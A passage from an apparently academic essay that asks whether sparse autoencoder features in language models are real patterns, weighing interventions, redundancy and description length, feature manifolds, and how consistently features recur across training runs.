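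4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With a plural subject and the past tense, it outputs "were".
5. Let the model finish and check whether it also predicts "were".
6. Repeat this for many pairs of sentences. The share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The two sentences differ in tense because, if both were in the present, a researcher could copy the network's entire final state from the source and get the expected answer, "are", without having found where the network stores number. With this pair, the expected answer is "were", which the model wouldn't give for either sentence unaltered. The test should also include pairs that differ only in the number of the cabinets, since copying the subject's number should then change nothing.

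This is a much stronger test of projection than a label score. The algorithm has to predict a specific word after a change that never occurs in normal text, and the same feature has to work in every sentence. In their 2026 reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald cite causal interventions, behavioural tests and probes as evidence that language models represent hierarchical sentence structure. They add that these representations don't always generalise as people's do. This evidence isn't specific to sparse dictionaries, so it supports the existence of underlying features more than it supports any particular dictionary feature.

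### Can any network be said to carry out any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues pressed the worry in 2025 that causal abstraction is trivial, and Millière also discusses it. Any network seems to carry out any algorithm if the mapping between them is complicated enough. A network's activations normally differ from one sentence to the next, so a complicated formula can recover almost any fact about the sentence from them. Someone could compute the algorithm's variables for each sentence separately and build a mapping that assigns the right values to each set of activations. To "change" a variable, the mapping would look up other activations that happen to produce the required output. The mapping would then perform the computation attributed to the network.

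Millière takes two replies from work by Geiger, Harding and Icard. One is to allow only fairly simple mappings, such as linear transformations of the activations that ignore small differences. The other, to which Millière gives more weight, is to require that the algorithm generalise, so that it also predicts the results of new interventions and the model's behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. A mapping that only stores the right answers for known sentences cannot predict the answer for a new one.

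Restricting the mapping means somebody has to decide how simple it must be, and a network might store a variable in a way that no linear mapping captures. Generalisation is the better requirement because it doesn't depend on such a decision, although a flexible mapping with enough training examples might also generalise to some extent. Dictionary features do fairly well on both requirements because each is a single direction with a simple activation rule, and training fixes the direction and the rule before anyone chooses the algorithm.

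Choosing among many features brings some flexibility back, and Korznikov and colleagues' experiments show how much this can matter. They used a test called RAVEL, in which a successful edit makes the model output Japan as Paris's country while still giving French as the language spoken there. The test copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", using a trained mask to select which features to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

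The fully trained dictionary scored 0.72 to 0.74, and a dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored up to 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues infer that success at such editing can't distinguish learned features from random ones. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

Their closest match was only partly random, however. Training could change each direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This leaves room for a perpendicular part of size $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, which training can choose freely. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction could move a long way towards a meaningful one and still satisfy the rule.

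The score was 0.57 to 0.62 with completely random directions and 0.63 with a random encoder. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the intended one. The trained dictionary's gain over that baseline was about two or three times that of the random directions. Learned directions therefore seem to contribute something to causal editing, but without these controls a reader would have credited them with the entire gain.

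### What Ladyman and Ross already require

Millière's proposal differs from Ladyman and Ross's view, although both tie real patterns to what would happen under other conditions. Those conditions can involve a change to the input or a change to the model. Held-out text is enough to test whether the Arabic unit would have been active if a passage had been in Arabic. But an intervention is needed to test whether switching the unit off during an Arabic passage would have made the model's predictions worse.

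A pattern can support predictions about new cases without supporting predictions about the effects of interventions. A barometer's reading helps predict storms, including ones nobody has observed yet, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The relation between the reading and the storm is still a real pattern by any reasonable standard, and it supports counterfactuals because both depend on air pressure. Ladyman and Ross's first condition admits such patterns, and their definition doesn't require a real pattern to cause what it helps predict.

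Ladyman and Ross's condition is therefore weaker than Millière's, as it should be, since Millière describes algorithms as a special class of real patterns. The claim that the network computes with a feature is stronger than the claim that the feature is a real pattern in the activations. Labels and probes alone show only that the feature correlates with something, as a barometer reading does with the weather, and not that the network uses it.

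### An experiment that would settle it

The most informative experiment would use about 500 features drawn at random from one dictionary, so that nobody could pick the good ones. Researchers would write down each feature's label, the domain in which the label should hold, and the predicted effect of changing the feature's strength. They would base these predictions on one kind of text, then test them with new interventions on other kinds of text within the stated domain.

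Researchers testing a feature's predictions would put features from a dictionary with random directions through the same procedure, with equally strong interventions and equally careful labels. They would also compare each prediction with that of a rule that uses only the current token. A feature that predicts no better than this rule may only reflect a pattern in the text.

If the random features passed 5% of the time, we would expect about 25 of the 500 trained ones to pass by luck. A count close to 25 would mean that the procedure can make almost any direction appear to succeed, and that we have no more reason to consider the trained features part of the computation than the random ones. If 200 passed, at least 175 of them would probably support predictions about what the network does on new inputs and under changes that no one had tried when they wrote the labels.

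## Is a feature redundant given a shorter description?

A feature can predict everything its label implies and still be redundant. Suppose ten features all predict correctly, on new text and under interventions, but a single broader feature predicts just as much as the ten together. Ladyman and Ross's second condition was meant to exclude such redundant features. In Suñé and Martínez's repaired version, the ten are dispensable if they add nothing to what a simpler pattern predicts.

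### Splitting and absorption

As in the example of the coloured shapes, rewarding sparsity can lead an autoencoder to learn many narrow features instead of a few broad ones. The result is *feature splitting*, in which several features replace one broader feature, often one that appears in a smaller dictionary.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B represent the first letters of words. One dictionary had separate features for lower-case "l" and capital "L" instead of a single feature for the letter. The researchers detected such splits by building a classifier from the best feature, then from the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature clearly improved the classifier for L but made little difference for N.

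The same study described *feature absorption*, a problem related to splitting but more troublesome. Feature 6510 of one dictionary seemed to stand for words that start with S. It identified such words with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of the words it picked that were correct with the share of all the correct words that it picked, and 1 is perfect.) But the feature was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell. Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", supplied the information instead. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and measured the effect of switching off each feature, 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the direction for "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12), but it was active enough on "short" to contribute about as much of that direction as 6510 normally does. After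 the researchers removed the overlap, switching off 1085 no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption follows from the reward for sparsity. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary without absorption needs two active features to represent it. If the "short" feature includes some of the S direction, the S feature can stay off, and the reconstruction is just as good with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the unit for the common feature stayed off whenever that rare feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and they found it in every one of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested.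 It was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. The results are from 2024 and the models were small, but the argument doesn't depend on model size.

An S feature with gaps isn't exactly redundant, but its rule, "starts with S, except in 'short' and some other words", is longer than "starts with S", and the exceptions don't correspond to any difference in how the model spells. A linear classifier that the researchers trained directly on first letters did better than any dictionary's features, and it needs about as many weights as one feature. The real pattern is probably the one that the classifier captures, and feature 6510 is an imperfect copy of it. Splitting is harder to judge because the answer depends on whether the narrow features carry information that the broad one lacks.

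### A parent and its ten children

An invented example, not taken from any study, makes this precise. A parent feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a larger dictionary splits it into ten children. Each child is active on 100 of the parent's tokens, and no two are ever active together. If the activity looks random, a record of whether a feature is on or off over $N$ tokens takes about

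$$N\left[\,p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\right]$$

bits, where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. That is about 8,079 bits for the parent and 1,141 for each child, or 11,408 for all ten. The children's records together contain the parent's, because the parent is active whenever one of them is. The additional 3,300 bits or so specify which child it was.

Let the data be the network's activations on these tokens, and suppose first that the children differ in a way that matters, for example because the activations point in a slightly different direction for each child. Someone who has the parent's record can then shorten the description of the activations by learning which child was active, so the parent doesn't make the children redundant. The ten children together contain everything in the parent, but they are more complex, so they don't make the parent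 redundant either.

Now suppose the split is arbitrary, with the parent's 1,000 tokens assigned to the ten children at random. The children add nothing to the parent, and the parent is simpler than the ten together, so the set of ten is redundant. But a single child still passes the test, even though it adds nothing to the parent either. It is much simpler than the parent, and under Suñé and Martínez's definition, only a simpler pattern can make another redundant.

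| Candidate | Bits to record it | If the children differ | If the split is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 8,079 | passes | passes |
| All ten children, as a set | 11,408 | passes | fails |
| One child | 1,141 | passes | passes |

The arbitrary child is hard to defend. About 670 of its 1,141 bits help to locate the parent's activity, and the other 470 record which of the parent's tokens it happened to receive. It therefore resembles the padded string Q, but unlike Q it has no simpler alternative, because the clean pattern behind it is larger than the child.

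The verdict thus depends on whether we judge one feature or a whole set. Suñé and Martínez compare one pattern with one other, so they avoid the general question, still open in information theory, of how to express which particular items of information two sources share. For dictionaries, the set seems the better unit, because accepting the arbitrary children one at a time produces a list that uses 3,300 bits for no gain. The verdict on the set is also more stable. If we measure the features' rules instead of their firing records, one child's rule takes about as many bits as the parent's, so a trivial difference could decide whether the child passes. Ten rules take about ten times as many bits as one, so the set still fails.

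### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

In 2024, before most of the work on comparing dictionaries, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to judge whole dictionaries by how briefly they describe a network's activations. They imagine a sender who transmits the activations to a receiver who has the decoder. If $k$ of the dictionary's $m$ features are active on a token, and each strength takes $b$ bits, the message for that token takes at most about

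$$k\,(b+\log_2 m)$$

bits, because the sender has to specify which features are active as well as how strongly. Sparser descriptions have a smaller $k$ but usually need a larger $m$, which makes each feature's address longer. The best dictionary balances the two. Ayonrinde and colleagues used this measure only to choose among dictionaries that they had trained in the usual way, and left training on it directly to future work.

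For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, about 65 of them active per token, the formula gives 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens is the opposite extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for it, but their own formula gives about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their point that extreme sparsity is wasteful still holds, though by a smaller margin.

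They also admit that the comparison with the raw activations is slightly unfair because the dictionary misses 7% of the variance, but a rough calculation suggests that it is very unfair. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and spread evenly over the 768 activations. Sending the errors then takes $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07)\approx 1.9$ fewer bits per activation than sending the activations themselves, or about 1,470 fewer bits per token. The dictionary's message takes 1,405 bits, which cancels nearly all of this saving. A better code might save more, but on this estimate most of the apparent compression comes from omitting the missing 7% of the variance.

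Description length is more informative when the dictionaries being compared have the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared such dictionaries for a collection of handwritten digits. The dictionary with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. Sparser dictionaries had features close to whole digits from the collection, and denser ones had small fragments. The result is attractive, but the images were far simpler than a language model's activations.

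They also used description length to separate useful splits from wasteful ones. Take two on/off features, A and B, each active 10% of the time. A dictionary can contain these two features or three mutually exclusive ones for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three are always sparser. But if A and B are independent, the three take 0.95 bits per token to record and the two take 0.94, so the split is slightly wasteful. If A and B occur together 8% of the time, the three take only 0.69 bits, so the split is worthwhile. An autoencoder that minimises only the number of active features would split them in both cases.

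Nested features such as "animal" and "bird" allow a code in which the sender reports whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code is always shorter than one with exclusive features for birds and for other animals. It also reverses absorption, because "animal" stays active for birds. However, the saving can be tiny. For the parent and ten children, the nested code takes 8,079 bits plus $1{,}000\times\log_2 10$, or 11,401 in total, only 7 fewer than before. In a case like this, training for shorter firing records would do very little to discourage absorption.

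### Swapping features between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features of a larger dictionary add anything to a smaller one. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features between them, a procedure they call stitching. Adding a feature from a larger dictionary improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction if the feature carries new information. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the reconstruction gets worse because it now includes the information twice.

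Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by direction. A feature counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This threshold predicted fairly well whether adding a feature to the smaller dictionary would help. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding all the novel features reduced the squared error by almost 10%. The remaining features could replace groups of similar ones in the smaller dictionary, which almost always made the description sparser.

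So larger dictionaries contain both new information and finer versions of old information. But a lower error doesn't guarantee a shorter description, because the additional features also take up space in the message. Leask and colleagues report the average number of active features and the error for all eight dictionaries, so we can apply the same rough code as before, with 7 bits per strength and evenly spread errors. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the part of the message about features grows by about 450 bits per token, and the part about errors shrinks by about 480. The totals for all eight sizes differ by at most about 80 bits, out of several thousand. By this crude measure there is no best size, which is what people who regard dictionaries as convenient ways of dividing activation space would expect.

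The second experiment tested whether the features of a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. This *meta-dictionary* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the labels of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature's own label out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a dictionary of similar size trained directly on the activations.

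They conclude that no dictionary size yields *canonical* units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. This is a serious problem for the strong feature hypothesis but less of one for the Einstein feature, since a rainforest realist doesn't require real things to be indivisible. The Einstein feature would be redundant only if its parts contained all its information, and the meta-dictionary explained just 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% may be noise, or it may include information the model stores about Einstein but not about any other famous German scientist. An experimenter could test this by replacing the Einstein direction with the sum of its parts and asking the model about relativity.

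### Many features along one curve

The shorter description may also be a shape instead of another list of directions. In the best-known early example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped dictionary features with similar directions and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

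Counting dimensions does not distinguish a circular feature from two unrelated one-dimensional features, since both take up two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature with coordinates $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the coordinates are independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, or if the feature is a mixture of simpler parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent, since one restricts the other to two values, and it is not a mixture, since both coordinates are nonzero on most of the circle.

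To find out whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They assigned day number $\alpha$ the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

and moved the model's activations from one day's position to another's, while setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire layer. A plane taken from a group of dictionary features worked nearly as well as one fitted for the purpose, and far better when the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier. GPT-2 has the circle too, but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as guessing would. Its circle is a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't seem to use for this task.

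The circle contains the order of the days, which seven features with labels like "Wednesday" do not. It also covers cases between the days. In Mistral 7B, for example, "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday. The circle needs two directions instead of seven and supports more predictions, so the seven features may be dispensable as a set.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found the same arrangement in a task with many more values in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They found ten features for this, each active over a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.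 The ten features *tile* the curve, meaning that each covers one stretch of it. The researchers could change where the model broke the line by changing the activations within those six dimensions.

The curve is the shorter description. In a layer with $n$ activations, ten directions take $10n$ numbers, while six directions and the positions of 150 points take $6n+900$, which is less when $n$ is above 225. The curve is also more accurate, since the features reproduce it only with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two views of one object, but they say breaking it into many features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. The features were still useful in practice because they led the researchers to the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports features with similar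 hill-shaped ranges and notes that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

Tiling could also crowd out other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a simple circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they allowed dozens of features. In their mathematical model, the $i$-th most common underlying feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and tiling one with $n$ dictionary features reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of underlying features that a dictionary of size $N$ discovers grows only as

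$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, one common curve took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million entries that the dictionary found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from additional features. The weekday circle varies like this too. Engels and colleagues found that it is more like a cone, with strength as a further dimension. That is some reason to think the extreme simulation exaggerates the problem.

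Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of autoencoder. They collected activations for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the date. In the ideal case, a few features span the space that contains a concept's curve, and the same few are active everywhere on it. The dictionaries they tested needed many more features than the curve has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they became active once a decade, while others followed the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this *dilution*, because the features overlap too much for a clean tiling but aren't compact enough to capture the curve as a whole. They suggest that dilution explains why two training runs can divide the same curve differently.

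To judge such features as a set, a researcher first has to find the set. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, grouping features by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to put the right features together. Grouping them by which tend to be active together and which exclude each other worked better. It recovered the groups for temperature and colour and found an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. This second method is unreliable when features respond to several things, and an error in the grouping would carry over to any verdict about redundancy.

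### The network that draws giraffes

A thought experiment from an online forum shows how good features can be redundant even if they don't split or tile anything. Imagine a network that draws whatever animal the user names. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. An autoencoder trained on the second half might well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". People could label these features easily, and the labels would predict the drawings. But the giraffe feature adds nothing for anyone who knows the fifty numbers. Given suitable attribute values, the network will even draw a unicorn, although it was never trained on one and no dictionary feature stands for it.

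Compressing ordinary activations might favour the wrong description here. If the data contained only 1,000 animals, each always drawn the same way, naming the animal would take about 10 bits, while giving fifty attributes at 7 bits each would take 350. The list of animals fails only when individual giraffes differ or when the data include interventions like the one that produces the unicorn. A redundancy test that uses only recorded text can therefore select variables the network doesn't use over the ones it does.

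One reply is that language models perform a huge number of different tasks, but only a few at a time. A dictionary of limited size has no room for 1,000 animal features if every other task needs features too, so it may represent animals with the fifty attributes instead. This is plausible, but Michaud and colleagues' model suggests the opposite for very common concepts, where extra features can be worth adding even if they leave less room for rarer concepts. And a single giraffe feature would pass the repaired test for the same reason as a single arbitrary child, because its record is simpler than that of the fifty attributes together.

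### When both descriptions can stand

On a scale-relative ontology, the features for "l" and "L" can coexist with a broader one for the letter. The broad feature is the shorter description for predicting how the model spells a word, since only the letter matters for that. The narrow features add information when predicting whether the model treats the word as a name, because capitalization matters too. Chanin and colleagues likewise regard splitting a feature this way as mostly harmless.

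Knowing which of the arbitrary children a token was assigned to doesn't help at any scale, so redundancy counts against these children. It also counts against the gaps in the S feature, because the model spells "short" like any other word with S.

Features that tile a curve are harder to defend on grounds of scale, because the ten counting features and the curve describe the same activations on the same tokens at nearly the same level of detail. A researcher can keep the features as a convenient approximation, much as a polygon approximates a circle, but shouldn't count them as ten separate discoveries. If one of them had an effect that its place on the curve didn't predict, that feature should be counted separately.

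In the giraffe example, the two descriptions apply to different domains. Anyone who knows that a drawing shows a giraffe can predict a long neck without knowing the fifty numbers, so "giraffe" is a real pattern in the drawings. In the second half of the network, "giraffe" is redundant, and a researcher who wants to change what the network draws should look for the attributes instead.

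## Features found with only one training run or one dataset

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different dictionaries. If a feature appears in only one of them, it may be an accident of that training run, or the other run may have missed it. Both runs may also have found the same region of activation space but divided it differently, as might happen with the circle of weekdays.

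### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the first dictionary and $\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the second, the algorithm finds the matching $\pi$ that maximises

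$$\sum_i \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\;\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

They did this once with the decoder's directions and once with the encoder's weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is close in this space because random directions are nearly perpendicular. The similarities also fell into a high group and a low group, so the threshold isn't entirely arbitrary.

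For a dictionary with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 30%. On Pythia, the overlap shrank as the dictionary grew and as more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which may explain why earlier studies, which used smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, found an overlap above 90%. In the conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK produces less overlap because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the activations can replace one active feature with another.

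They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, independently across runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur nearly every time and others almost never.

Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but some unshared features had good labels too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Another unshared feature was active on definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples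 for their high scores, so they don't indicate how common such features are.

### Stable and unstable features

To study recurrence feature by feature, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They chose one dictionary as the anchor and estimated the chance that each of its features would reappear in a new run:

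$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The bracketed expression equals 1 if run $k$ contains at least one sufficiently similar direction and 0 otherwise. A feature is stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

The average was about 0.75, much higher than 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions and used a different network and a smaller dictionary. Roughly half of the features were stable, and 8 to 10% were unstable. More training didn't remove the unstable ones, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

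Unstable and stable features differ in content. Among features with reasonably good labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

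Unstable features also contribute less than stable ones to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable features, then a set of unstable features four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Switching off the unstable features made little difference to either measure, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage.

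Like Heap and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found good labels for the features of a random network (a randomly initialised GPT-2), but hardly any of those features were stable. So stability, unlike a good label, is evidence that a feature reflects what the network learned in training.

All these runs processed the text in the same order, which probably made their dictionaries more alike. Features may recur less often across fully independent runs.

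### What a failure to recur proves

A researcher can test a feature for projectibility, Ladyman and Ross's first condition, even if it appears in only one dictionary. The feature's direction and activation rule are already fixed, and all the dictionaries describe the same network, so the results of tests on new text or with interventions don't depend on the other dictionaries. Projectibility is a property of the pattern, and it stays the same however many searches find that pattern.

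Projectibility does not guarantee recurrence, since many features of the random GPT-2 rarely recur even though their labels work on new passages.

A feature's failure to recur is still evidence that it isn't real, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often training runs miss real features. Suppose a run misses a certain kind of real feature 30% of the time and an accidental one 95% of the time. Each run without the feature then multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.30/0.95. If the runs are independent, eight such runs reduce the odds by a factor of about 10,000. But if real features of this kind are so rare in the text that runs miss them 90% of the time, eight such runs reduce the odds by only about a third.

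Rare features seem harder to find. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, 2025) matched features across separate runs on Pythia 160M. The average similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. But Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of unshared features that were active more often than the shared ones. A frequently active unshared feature is more suspicious than a rare one, because there were many examples from which a second run could have learned it.

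Song and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the agreement between dictionaries understates how well each one recovers the true features. They generated data from 80 true features and trained dictionaries with room for 160. Each true feature had a close match in each dictionary, with an average similarity of 0.95. The average similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.77, because each dictionary had several acceptable directions for some of the true features and different runs settled on different ones.

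An unshared feature fails the first condition if its own predictions fail. The Supreme Court feature's label did well on passages that weren't used to write it, so the feature probably passes as a pattern in the activations. The small effect of switching off unstable features in GPT-2 is some reason to doubt that it also supports predictions about interventions.

### When the subspace recurs but the features don't

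A feature's failure to recur may matter more for the second condition, because it can indicate that a better description exists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features are less spread out in activation space than those of an equal number of stable features. They also found that the subspace that best fits the unstable features of one run fits those of other runs nearly as well. So the unstable features stay in largely the same region even though their individual directions change with the seed.

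To show how this could happen, they built an artificial dataset in 32 dimensions from 100 true features. Eighty of these pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. Their features for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run and matched the true ones poorly. But the region these features covered was far more similar from run to run than chance would explain.

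One of these poorly matched features can still pass the first condition. Its direction and rule are definite, so they can support predictions about new data points. The second condition is harder to meet, and a rough calculation shows why. On average, 1.6 of a data point's eight features come from the plane. At 7 bits per number, as in the earlier calculations, giving the position in the plane takes two numbers, or 14 bits. If a dictionary uses 20 learned features for the plane and 1.6 of them are active on average, recording which ones and how strongly takes

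$$1.6\times(7+\log_2 20)\approx 18$$

bits, and the reconstruction still contains errors. The plane also takes only a tenth as many numbers to describe as 20 separate directions. Someone who already knows the plane gains little or nothing from the learned features, so as a set they are redundant.

Recording which of the 20 true features are present is a better description than the plane. It takes only about 8 bits, because the true features always have a strength of 1. Gerasimov and colleagues partially recovered these features by subtracting the well-identified features from the data points and clustering what was left. This isn't a practical method, because it required knowing how many true features there were. But it shows that unstable dictionary features can be a sign of underlying features that the autoencoder failed to separate.

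The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable features there spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which is not a compact region. By Gerasimov and colleagues' figures, a dictionary has about 1,300 to 1,600 unstable features, of which two or three are active on a typical token. Replacing those two or three with more than 450 coordinates would make the description of each token much longer. The subspace is therefore a good description of what the runs have in common, but it doesn't shorten the description of the activations.

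It may, however, consist of many small planes and curves, each of which a few features divide up arbitrarily. Bhalla and colleagues' results on dilution would be consistent with this. If researchers could find these small regions, they could make the same comparison for each one as in the artificial dataset. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises that way. They also found that when they started a dictionary from features that recur often and trained it further, some of the features became less stable. This suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. Many unstable features are probably redundant, but showing this for a particular feature requires identifying the simpler pattern that replaces it.

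### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs and try to improve it. If features recur, other people can reuse the labels and check claims about the features. Consistency also gives outsiders some reason to trust a dictionary trained on data they can't inspect. Song and colleagues add that stability matters even to people who regard dictionaries as merely useful, because it makes a set of features more useful.

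Song and colleagues think that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the score is the average similarity between matched features, not the share of features above a threshold. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

The two papers disagree about which kind of dictionary is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK did best, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues' results agree with Paulo and Belrose's. On GPT-2, fewer than 1% of features were unstable with the L1 penalty, compared with 5 to 12% for TopK, though the L1 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately at comparable sparsity. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the L1 dictionary had many rarely active features,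 which lowered its average consistency. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the settings and the measure.

In theory, any two TopK dictionaries must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale, if every reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and no activation can be the sum of two different combinations of $k$ dictionary features. Real dictionaries leave errors, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that, without such strong assumptions, many different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction. It proposes narrowing the choice by putting the features in a fixed order and training initial segments of increasing length to reconstruct the activations on their own. Good reconstruction doesn't show that two dictionaries agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)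 reports that dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens perform much like one trained on 500 million by several functional measures, but that similar performance doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

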